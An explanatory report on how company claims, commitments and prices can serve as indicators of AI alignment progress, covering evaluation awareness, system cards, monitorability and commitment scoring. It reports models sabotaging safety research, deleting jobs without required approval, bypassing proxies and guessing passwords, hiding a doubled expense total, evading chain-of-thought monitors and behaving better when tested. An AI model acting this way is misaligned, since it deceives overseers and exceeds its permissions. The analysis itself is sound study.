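# Company claims, governance commitments and market prices as indicators of AI safety progress

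## How a hidden quantity is measured through indicators

AI alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. Alignment progress is improvement over time in how reliably systems do this, relative to the reliability their capabilities require. A model that works unsupervised for a day on a company's servers needs to be more reliable than one that drafts emails, so a new model can behave better than its predecessor and still be further from the reliability it needs.

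Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable language models, test how their models behave and publish some of the results. Nobody inside or outside these companies can measure alignment directly. Governments, customers and investors still have to judge it, so they use indicators, which are observable quantities that stand in for one they cannot observe. They look at a company's claims about its latest model, its promises about what it will do, or the market prices set by people with money at stake.

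### Why tests do not settle the matter

The obvious alternative is to test the model and ignore the rest. The trouble comes from the words "including when nobody is watching". Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats this as a problem of statistical identification. Let θ be a complete account of how a model would behave in every situation, and let E be a finite set of tests. Each θ implies a probability distribution P_θ over the results D that the testers might record. Two accounts θ and θ′ are indistinguishable under E if

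P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every possible D.

A model that behaves well everywhere and a model that behaves well only when something marks the situation as a test can both satisfy this equation, so good test results fit both equally well. Santos-Grueiro built a small example by further training Llama-3.2-3B, an open model from Meta, until it complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and diverged when the prompt only implied one. The example proves that such models can exist, but not how common they are. A failed test is still good evidence of a fault.

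The argument holds only if models can tell a test from real use, and to a fair degree they can. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. The transcripts were drawn from a collection of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. The score was the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 means guessing. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models. Li and colleagues did not measure how often models consider the question unprompted, or whether they act on the answer.

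*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model remarked so often on being tested that the evaluator no longer trusted the results. More realistic tests would help, but perhaps only to a limited extent. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which describes work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the risks in question arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably do not yet give to models. A model given such a task therefore has some reason to suspect that it is being tested.

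Outsiders have even less evidence, because they run few of the tests and rely on the developer's account of the rest. Company statements, commitments and market prices are at least public and dated, and anyone can count them. They might also reflect information that insiders or investors have and the public lacks.

### Validity, reliability and Goodhart's law

Psychologists had the same difficulty measuring intelligence and anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, distinguished two situations. In the first, the tester can check the test's criterion validity, meaning whether it agrees with or predicts an independent measure of the thing that matters. For example, an employer who gives applicants a test with blocks cares only whether the scores predict good work, and can find out by hiring people and later comparing their work with their scores.

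In other cases no available criterion is good enough, and the tester has to ask whether the indicator has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives an example from American healthcare. Programmes for patients with complex conditions wanted to enrol those with the greatest care needs, and used predicted care costs as a proxy for need. But costs also depend on access to care, and Black patients had incurred much lower costs than white patients with comparable needs. In one model that researchers analysed, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this, because the mistake was treating costs as needs.

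A measure is reliable if repeating it, or using a different rater, gives the same result. Jacobs and Wallach describe the case of Tim Clifford, a New York schoolteacher with more than 26 years' experience, whom a statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. Ratings of AI companies would likewise be unreliable if two graders gave the same safety policy different marks.

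A reliable indicator can still be wrong. Jacobs and Wallach write the nth reading of a person's height as

ĥₙ = h + εₙ,

where h is the true height and εₙ the error. If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings settles on h. But suppose the readings come from dating websites. Both men and women overstate their height there, men more often and by more, and a million profiles will average to the wrong number. Collecting more statements from AI companies runs into the same wall if all of them lean the same way.

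The dating profile also illustrates Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: an indicator stops being informative once people benefit from changing it. People probably tell a doctor their height fairly accurately, because they gain nothing by exaggerating. Santos-Grueiro notes the same problem in machine learning, where optimising a system for a measurable score can make the score diverge from the intended goal. Likewise, a published safety policy is better evidence of care when nobody asks for one than when contracts depend on having one.

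A quantity can still be measured without a criterion. Cronbach and Meehl's example is the thermometer. People first judged heat by touch, which is unreliable, and found that a column of mercury roughly agreed with it. Observers reading the mercury agreed with each other, samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading, and physicists eventually worked out why mercury expands. By then people trusted the thermometer more than the sense of touch they had first used to check it.

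This worked because each check added new evidence. Jacobs and Wallach warn that measures can agree without adding any. COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, would probably agree with other scores that also count arrests, but all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest. Similarly, two rankings of AI companies could agree just because both draw on the companies' own documents. Cronbach and Meehl observe that when two measures of one construct disagree, the disagreement alone does not show whether the problem lies in one measure, the other, or the idea behind both.

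### Cheap talk and costly signals

Unlike the mercury in a thermometer, a company that sells AI models may gain a great deal from looking safe. Economics has better tools than psychology for interpreting indicators when their source has this kind of incentive.

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make without expense or penalty, whether or not it is true. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. If a firm has a demanding job and an easy one, and Sally would be miserable in the wrong one, she tells the truth and the firm can believe her, even though lying would carry no penalty. But if the demanding job pays better and the firm can barely monitor performance,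 Sally claims high ability whether or not she has it, so the firm learns nothing from her claim.

In the case in between, Sally's ability is some number t, and she wants the firm to believe it is t + b, a little more than the truth. If the firm discounts every claim by c, she adds c to her claim, so exact figures are uninformative. But if the firm recognises only a few broad grades, claiming the next grade up might put her in a job she cannot do, so she reports her own grade honestly. Sobel and Crawford proved that, under standard assumptions, the sender in equilibrium always reveals only which interval the truth lies in. The closer the two parties' interests are, the more the receiver can learn.

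An AI developer asked "is your model well aligned?" seems close to the Sally who wants the better-paid job, because answering "yes" helps sales and calms regulators whether or not it is true. The comparison is imperfect, since a developer that overclaims may later face lawsuits, lost customers or departing staff. Some statements can also be checked. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. In those models, a listener can learn something from what the speaker leaves out.

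A costly signal is an act that costs less for a sender who has the claimed quality than for one who lacks it. The idea goes back to *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which models two groups of workers, with productivity 1 and 2. Employers can see a worker's education but not their productivity. Counting both money and effort, y units of education cost the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2. Employers pay a wage of 2 to anyone with at least y\* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

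A less productive worker skips education if 1 > 2 − y\*, which means y\* > 1. A more productive worker acquires it if 2 − y\*/2 > 1, which means y\* < 2. For any y\* between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers acquire education, so the employers' belief about it is correct. At y\* = 1.5, a more productive worker nets 1.25 with education and 1 without it, while a less productive worker would net only 0.5 with it. Education doesn't raise anyone's productivity in this example, and it informs employers only because it costs less productive workers more.

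So a signal's expense alone does not make it informative. Spence notes that if a signal costs good and bad senders the same, they all make the same choice, and nobody can use it to tell them apart. He adds that a signal's cost can be related to one kind of ability and not another, which is a serious problem for AI. A rich company can afford a large safety team more easily than a poor one can, so having such a team may distinguish rich companies from poor ones but give outsiders little information about whose models behave as intended.

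The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, brought the idea to AI policy. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price on backing down, which is a looser condition than Spence's. CSET distinguishes four mechanisms:

- Tying hands means committing in public, for instance to test and evaluate models.
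- Sunk costs come at the start, as with large investments in testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall due later, as with continuing verification of AI systems.
- Reducible costs come up front but the sender can win them back over time, as with investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that companies may count such costs differently from governments.

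A public promise constrains a company only if somebody will punish a breach, and only while the company loses more by breaking the promise than by keeping it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group in Washington, argued that voluntary transparency commitments are unstable for this reason (CDT 2025). As models grow more capable they may earn more, and any delay that a promise requires becomes more expensive. The same promise can therefore go from strong to weak evidence within two years.

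A company's actions can be hard to interpret as indicators of safety progress. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release. Withholding a product reduces sales, but selected technology partners still got access, which limited the loss, and news of a model too powerful to release may also serve as advertising. Anthropic cited the model's skill at cyberattacks as its reason, so the decision is some evidence that the company is cautious but hardly any that the model pursues what people intend.

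### An invented example

The numbers here are made up, to show how much the difference between cheap talk and a costly signal can matter. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a developer's models are well aligned or badly aligned. The developer announces "our best-aligned model yet". Well-aligned developers (those with well-aligned models) say this 95% of the time and badly aligned ones 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule the probability that this developer is well aligned becomes

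0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

Suppose 60% of well-aligned developers and 20% of badly aligned ones give outside evaluators access to an unreleased model and let them publish whatever they find.

| What the observer sees | Frequency if well aligned | Frequency if badly aligned | Probability of "well aligned" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| No claim | 5% | 10% | 33% |
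| The act | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| No act | 40% | 80% | 33% |

How far an indicator moves the observer depends on the ratio between the two frequencies. The ratio is about 1.06 for the claim and 3 for the act, so it would take around twenty independent claims to move the observer as far as one act, and announcements from the same marketing department are not independent. A missing claim is as informative as a missing act, but an observer will find the claim missing in only 7.5% of developers, compared with 60% for the act.

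Goodhart's law can raise the 20%. If customers start to reward the act and half of the badly aligned developers learn to perform it, the 75% falls to about 55%. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises worries about how easily AI developers can fake such signals and how perverse incentives change what the signals mean.

Nobody knows the real frequencies, which is a harder problem. The employers in Spence's account learn theirs by watching people work after hiring them and revising their beliefs before the next round. With AI models, that later observation is patchy. A visible failure reveals something, but a year without one is what one would expect from both a well-aligned model and a badly aligned one that has had no occasion to misbehave.

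### Levels, trends and rankings

"Our best-aligned model yet" compares a model with its maker's earlier ones. It can be true of a model that is still badly aligned, and it leaves open whether a rival's model is better. A level, a trend and a ranking between companies are separate things to want from an indicator, and they need different assumptions. Write the recorded value as

m = a + b + noise,

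where a is alignment and b is whatever else pushes the number up. To read a level from m one has to know b. To read a trend it is enough that b stays the same over time, and to read a ranking, that b is the same for every company.

If everyone on a dating site added two centimetres to their height, the listed heights would be wrong but still in the right order. Men add more than women, however, so comparisons between the sexes are wrong too. Behavioural tests of AI models may have a bias that grows over time. Li and colleagues found that newer models recognise tests more easily. If some models also behave better when they recognise a test, which is uncertain, scores will rise from one generation to the next without any gain in alignment.

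Rankings can also go wrong for more ordinary reasons. Li and colleagues had models judge how test-like real transcripts were. Which model had written the transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variance in those judgments, and that alone could reorder the models under study. Uneven disclosure could also distort rankings. Samadi (2026) observes in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that system cards, the reports developers publish with their models, can leave out the evidence that matters most to a release decision. Some companies may leave out more than others.

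Even a sound ranking of companies would not show how safe any of them is in absolute terms. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again gives Anthropic the highest overall grade, but the institute's December 2025 edition found that even the strongest performers lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight. An interest rate can rise and fall over time, but it cannot rank companies because it is a single number for a whole economy.

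### Four questions for any indicator

The number used as an indicator might record a phrase in a company report, a grader's opinion of that phrase, or the price of a bond on a given afternoon. Describing plainly what the number records would have exposed much of the confusion about care costs and care needs.

Indicators differ in how much a company can control them. Spence used "signals" for things an applicant can alter and "indices" for things an applicant cannot, such as age. A company writes its own announcements, has some influence over the grades others give it, and has almost none over long-term interest rates. Goodhart's law is a threat when a company can control an indicator, but an indicator that no company can move may also have little to do with any company's models.

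People often don't ask which way an indicator should move if alignment improves, and the answer is not always clear. For example, a count of reported failures may rise because models behave worse or because a developer has started to look harder for failures.

How far an indicator can be trusted also depends on what it has been checked against. A second indicator drawn from the same documents is weak support. A record of how models behaved in real use would be much stronger, provided that somebody collected it without relying on the company's own account.

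## Alignment claims in developers' system cards

Most public claims about a model's alignment come from its developer's system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July of that year, runs to almost 200 pages and contains three kinds of claim:

- Comparative: Opus 5 is "our most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit".
- Categorical: "We therefore assess overall alignment risk as very low."
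- Numerical: Opus 5 continued sabotaging safety research "0.1% of the time (2 out of 1482 samples)".

The number comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested the model before release. Anthropic reprinted the institute's findings verbatim. The institute started the model partway through a task in which it had supposedly already begun to compromise AI safety research, and counted how often it continued.

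A reported rate depends on the sample and the setting, so it can be less reliable than it seems. Two cases in 1,482 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.5%. Anthropic also monitored internal use of Opus 5 and found attempts to bypass safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (individual model outputs). At just under that rate, ten million completions would contain almost a thousand attempts. The figure also covers only attempts that the monitoring software detected.

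### How the behavioural audit works

Anthropic's comparative claims rest mainly on its automated behavioural audit. One language model, the investigator, receives a short description of a scenario and simulates it for the model under test. The investigator writes the instructions and the user's messages, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Another model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores the tested model's behaviour on several dozen dimensions, such as deceiving users or helping with fraud.

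Anthropic tested Opus 5 on about 1,600 scenarios, most of them handwritten, and ran each twice. Some gave the model a real computer in an isolated environment. Another 163 began from real sessions at Anthropic that offered a good opportunity to subvert the company or its safety work.

Opus 5 scored better than Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on most dimensions, but it ignored explicit constraints slightly more than Mythos 5 did. In one transcript, the model had instructions to get fresh confirmation before deleting anything. It reasoned that the user's earlier request to "clean up the batch" was enough, and deleted 120 jobs.

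The scores are hard to interpret on their own, because the judge rates nearly every transcript on every dimension. A conversation about personal finance also gets a score for harmful sexual content. Suppose that scores run from 1 to 10 and that 16 of the 1,600 scenarios give a model the chance to help with fraud. A model that behaved as badly as possible in those 16 and perfectly in the rest would average

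(16 × 10 + 1,584 × 1) / 1,600 = 1.09.

Anthropic accordingly advises using the scores mainly to compare models.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic (2025) reviewed Claude Opus 4 in the summer of 2025 and judged the risk of misaligned autonomous actions to be "very low, but not completely negligible". It later described Opus 4.5 as "broadly well-aligned". In February 2026, it reported a comparably low overall rate of misaligned behaviour for Opus 4.6, though some kinds had increased.

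In April, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model "by a significant margin" and also the one that "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk", according to *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the model's system card. Both can be true because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

Later ratings depend on that one. Anthropic argues that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, a model from June, and doesn't appear to have more worrying alignment properties, so it adds no risk beyond what the company described for Mythos Preview and updated for Fable 5. The "very low" rating for Opus 5 therefore combines a comparison to earlier models with an older absolute rating, so if Anthropic misjudged Mythos Preview, it probably misjudged Opus 5 as well.

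In September 2026, Anthropic changed its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm, assessing it "as low rather than very low" in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incident disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, and referred readers to a risk report from August. Anthropic kept the rating at "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later.

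"Low" and "very low" seem to belong to one scale, since "low rather than very low" makes little sense otherwise. But the ratings were for different outcomes. In July, Anthropic rated the risk of "significantly harmful outcomes" that misaligned actions substantially enable as "very low", and in September it rated the risk of "catastrophic harm" as "low". Catastrophes are presumably a subset of significantly harmful outcomes, so they can't be more probable, and the change of wording doesn't explain the increase. The size of the increase is unknown because Anthropic attached no probability to "very low" in the Opus 5 card.

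The change also doesn't mean that Opus 5.5 is worse aligned than Opus 5. Anthropic's risk reports cover all of its models at the time of publication, so the August report presumably covered Opus 5 too. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), reports the best audit scores to date for the new model. The categorical claim got worse even though the comparative one improved, because the company had learned something about its models that it had not learned from the audit.

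One-word risk ratings are also easy to get wrong. Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 25 June because the alignment risk was "low" in the summary but "very low" in the corresponding chapter. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi complains that such ratings are "ultimately a function of vibes" because the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgment call. He still tentatively agrees that the risk remains "low" for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November 2026.

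### OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's September 2026 flagship, GPT-6 Astra, also improved on one measure while getting worse on another. Models like Astra write out a chain of thought, text they produce while working towards an answer, and OpenAI uses other software to monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting "a substantial decrease" in how well this monitoring works compared with previous models.

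In its safety overview, OpenAI says that Astra-class models could evade monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to do so. The company found no sign that the model concealed reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. It also says that Astra is less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

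The reassurance and the warning are connected, because testers record fewer violations when they detect a smaller share of them. As an invented example, suppose a model's true violation rate stays at 2% while the share that testers detect falls from 80% to 40%. The recorded rate would halve, from 1.6% to 0.8%, with no change in the model's behavior. Some of OpenAI's tests probably detect violations from actions alone. But where a test depends on the chain of thought, a lower score is weaker evidence of good behavior for Astra than it would have been for Sol.

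Readers can also misread the direction of an indicator. Forkast reported that chain-of-thought controllability, a model's ability to shape its own reasoning text, had "improved" from 16.1% in Sol to 60.9% in Astra. OpenAI had earlier found that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and had presented this as good news for monitoring. By that interpretation the increase is bad news, because a model that can control its reasoning text can more easily make it look innocent.

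Astra uses a looped architecture, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its work without writing anything down. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed, more by the precedent than by Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. He urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

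### Whether admissions are worth more than praise

Courts sometimes give extra weight to a statement that damages the person who made it, because people rarely invent such statements. Bayes' rule supports the same reasoning here. OpenAI had little to gain from falsely reporting a loss of monitorability, so readers can be fairly sure the loss occurred. The claim "best aligned yet" is weaker evidence, because a developer could make it almost as easily if it were false.

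A developer's admission of a fault is good evidence of that fault, but much weaker evidence of how the company compares with others. Developers can only admit faults they have looked for, and the company with the shortest list may have tested least. Some disclosure is also a matter of compliance. Anthropic, for example, maintains a framework for meeting its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. An admission that the law requires is weaker evidence of the company's candour.

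Some admissions may also serve as advertising, like the hacking skill that Anthropic gave as its reason for withholding Mythos Preview. By contrast, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5, working as an agent without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model it evaluated, an admission that seems unlikely to have been made for marketing.

The faults Anthropic disclosed in the Opus 5 card were closer to the eventual problem than its "very low" risk rating was. Anthropic reported that the model had tried to bypass a network proxy during evaluations, and that an intermediate version, accidentally logged out of a service, had tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. The company judged that occasional actions of this kind posed no significant risk, but by September it had raised its risk rating because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. This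 is only one case, and a card that lists dozens of faults will usually include one that resembles a later problem.

### Who chooses the tests and who grades them

Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations itself and chose the scenarios and dimensions, which it changes from one model to the next. The Opus 5 audit added dimensions for acting without required human approval, proposing security shortcuts and condescending to the user. For Opus 5.5, the company broadened its alignment testing to cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents.

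These changes probably make the tests better, since a fixed set of scenarios would miss newly discovered ways for a model to fail. But they also make scores from different system cards hard to compare. Anthropic plots earlier models beside the new one in each card, so a comparison within the Opus 5 card is reasonably fair, but the Opus 4 and Opus 5.5 scores from separate cards can't be used to measure a trend. Each "best yet" announcement is based on a separate comparison, using a somewhat different test.

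Some tests stop being useful because models reach the maximum score. Opus 5 reached the correct conclusion on every problem in an evaluation of careful investigation, where the right answer was always to leave a healthy machine alone. Anthropic points out that this evaluation mixes thoroughness with reluctance to act. The older Opus 4.7 had scored higher than Mythos 5 because it was more hesitant, not because it was more thorough. The scores alone would not have revealed this failure of construct validity.

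Anthropic uses its own models as graders. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, another set of notes on the Mythos Preview card, reports that Anthropic used to avoid self-grading by using a variant of its previous frontier model. For Mythos Preview, it used both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself, and found no evidence of favouritism. Anthropic also tested whether models rated a transcript more highly when told that Claude had written it. *Section 4b*, from the same notes, reports a bias of under 0.2 points out of 10 for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and a larger one for the earlier Haiku 4.5.

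That experiment rules out a judge's preference for its own model family's name, but not shared blind spots. If the judge and the model it grades both learned from similar data that a certain kind of evasive answer is fine, the judge will pass such answers no matter which model wrote them. Anthropic's staff read hundreds of the transcripts themselves, but there were tens of thousands.

Mythos 5, the judge for Opus 5, had continued to sabotage safety research in 13.6% of the UK institute's samples. That is a reason to use a second judge from another source, though it doesn't show that Mythos 5 grades badly.

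Anthropic also gave Mythos 5, a model related to Opus 5, access to many of its internal discussions and asked it to check a draft of the alignment chapter against them. Mythos 5 found the draft honest, but also found that it omitted how Opus 5 behaves when directing other AI agents and understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic then revised the chapter. Readers have only the company's account of what the review found.

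Even a perfect audit would cover only part of what users encounter. In the released product, safety classifiers can divert a risky request from Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8. With this diversion, the system scored slightly worse on some alignment dimensions because Opus 4.8 is less well aligned. Anthropic still considers the combination safer because Opus 4.8 is less able to help with dangerous tasks.

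### Evaluation awareness

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, examined whether models behave better when they recognise a test. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about principles that prohibit covert rule-breaking, and the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across their tests. But the model sometimes wrote in its chain of thought that it was probably being evaluated, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. They could not rule out that awareness explained part of the drop.

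Anthropic intervened more directly in Opus 4.6 by suppressing its internal representation of being evaluated. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes the result as "modest increases" in certain forms of misbehaviour. He agreed with Anthropic that awareness of being tested was not yet distorting the results much, but predicted that future Opus models would recognise tests better and say so less often.

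The Opus 5 results fit that prediction. In Anthropic's audit, Opus 5 said it suspected it was being tested less often than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5 did, and the company doesn't know why. When the UK institute asked models to distinguish records of real use from synthetic imitations, Opus 5 did best. The institute gave all five models in the table the same tests.

| Model | Continued sabotaging safety research | Reasoning and output disagreed | Distinguished real use from imitation |
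|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 1.7% | 5.0% | 84% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.8% | 2.7% | 72% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.8% | 5.4% | 86% |
| Mythos 5 | 13.6% | 15.6% | 88% |
| Opus 5 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 95% |

Opus 5 behaved best and was also the best at recognising tests, as would be expected if it behaved well because it knew it was being tested. But Mythos 5 was second best at recognising tests and behaved worst by a wide margin, so the ability to recognise a test does not by itself produce good scores. The institute could not be confident that good behaviour in its tests was representative of real use, and it noted some evidence that models can act on the awareness that they are being tested without mentioning it.

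Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In one case, an early version of Opus 5 was auditing expenses and noticed that it would count a receipt twice. In its visible reasoning, the model said it would note the overlap. The tool's translations at that point included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The model's final report gave the doubled total without a note. Anthropic ran the tool largely on transcripts that its monitors had already flagged, so the finding shows that unspoken awareness occurs but not how often.

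Spoken awareness is therefore a poor indicator, because a fall could mean that tests have become more realistic, that models are less suspicious, or that they are just as suspicious but write less of it down.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

A score can also improve for reasons that have little to do with safety work. Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this across dozens of language models. They collected each model's results on standard capability benchmarks and extracted the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of results that captures the most variation between models. If zᵢ is the list of model i's standardised results and w the weights, the model's capability score is

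cᵢ = w · zᵢ.

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" ranked models by general capability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. They agreed closely for many safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could therefore make a model more capable and present the resulting rise in such a score as progress in safety, a practice called safetywashing. Other benchmarks, including some for bias and sycophancy, had a weak or negative relationship with capability.

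A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, since people want models that avoid misconceptions, even if the improvement comes from capability. But its score is a poor indicator of alignment progress, which depends on reliability improving relative to the level that capabilities require.

Later tests try to separate the two. Ren and another group of colleagues released MASK in 2025. It first elicits what a model believes, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure, so knowing more does not raise a model's score. They found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Opus 5 lied slightly more on MASK than Sonnet 5 and Mythos Preview, although it was stronger than Sonnet 5 in most other respects.

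More capable models are also not necessarily better at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 describes it as less capable than the Mythos class. But when Anthropic tested both models in a web browser without extra safeguards, 0.93% of attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 and 29.7% against Mythos 5.

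Some other scores still conflate knowledge with honesty. One factual benchmark in the Opus 5 card subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives zero for declining to answer. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 on this net score because its accuracy was 11% higher, although its rate of false claims was also 6% higher. Anyone who read the net score as a measure of honesty would have wrongly concluded that Opus 5 was more honest.

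### Checking the claims from outside

The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman launched the website AISafetyClaims.org in 2025 to examine whether companies' published test results support their conclusions. This is a narrower task than measuring alignment, and the site mainly covers dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Stein-Perlman concluded that the reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly did not support their claims. Models often did well on tests of dangerous skills, and the companies usually failed to explain why those results still implied safety. He also argued that the companies' testing methods underestimated what their models could do.

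This kind of audit needs no access to a model, so anyone can repeat it, and it can expose a missing step in an argument. But a company can pass it by writing a better argument from the same evidence. It also can't detect results that a company left out, and it relies on the auditor's judgment of how much explanation is enough.

Evaluators with access to unpublished material or unreleased models can check more than public readers can. Anthropic removed passages from the public version of the 2025 report on Opus 4, but showed them to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and asked whether the removals were appropriate. METR also tested Opus 5.5 before its release.

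Outside estimates can make it easier to dispute a developer's claim that a model has not crossed a risk threshold. Anthropic's risk threshold for automated AI research concerns whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. Shortly before the Mythos 5.2 card appeared, METR estimated that research inside Anthropic was about 1.9 times faster, and possibly up to 3 times faster, with a newer internal model. thezvi cited that estimate in rejecting Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold.

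## Scoring companies on the 2023 White House commitments

Companies also make promises about their own conduct. Checking whether a company has hired outside experts to attack its model should be easier than checking whether the model behaves well unobserved, so promises look like a good thing to count. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, the first major set given to a government. Seven of the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed in July and the other eight in September. Apple followed in July 2024.

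In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 on whether they had kept their word. The commitments cover:

- red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its faults
- sharing information about risks
- securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy
- rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses
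- marking AI-generated images and sound
- public reporting
- research on societal risks
- work on problems such as climate change and cancer

### How the scoring works

The White House text has no criteria for judging whether a company has kept a commitment. Wang and colleagues took 30 phrases from it verbatim and turned each into a yes-or-no indicator, with between two and seven indicators per commitment. A company gets 1 on an indicator if its own public documents show that it meets the criteria, and 0 otherwise. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses don't count, and the researchers stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024. A company's score is the percentage of the 30 indicators on which it gets a 1.

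Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, which the paper calls substantial agreement. But about half of the final scores are 1s, and two people who each assigned 1s at random to half the combinations would agree about half the time. The whole team then discussed the 117 disagreements until it settled on a score for each. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

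### The results, and points for having nothing to secure

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%. According to the published abstract by Wang and colleagues, the 16 companies averaged 52% overall but only 17% on securing model weights, where 11 scored zero.

The results section of another version gives 53.3% and 22.9% instead. The second figure differs because in that version the researchers gave Palantir, which as far as they know does not develop frontier models, all three points for weight security by default. Those points raise the average from 8/48 (16.7%) to 11/48 (22.9%).

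Watermarking, the commitment with the highest average (92.2%), has the same problem on a larger scale. Eight companies received all four points because their main models produce neither images nor sound. Altogether, 36 of the 256 points in that version went to companies that lacked the relevant product, including half of Palantir's 14 points.

The scores also depend on counting every indicator equally, which gives public reporting, with seven indicators, more than twice the weight of model-weight security, with three. Counting each commitment equally instead would lower the mean score to 49% and put Microsoft ahead of Google.

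The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Membership explains some of the gap because it earned each company two points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Those two points add only 6.7 percentage points to a company's score, so most of the gap remains.

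### What a single point means

In the seventh commitment, companies promise "generally" to advance AI safety research. Twelve of the 16 companies earned the point for this commitment by producing research or developing research tools for safeguards and safety evaluations.

Scale AI earned its point for a benchmark that tests for knowledge useful in building weapons of mass destruction. Apple earned one for publishing papers on AI safety. Adobe got a 0 because the researchers did not count its work on fairness as safety research, and Inflection got a 0 because it belonged to a safety working group but showed no contribution of its own. OpenAI earned its point for its Preparedness Framework, which is a company policy on dangerous capabilities and barely counts as research.

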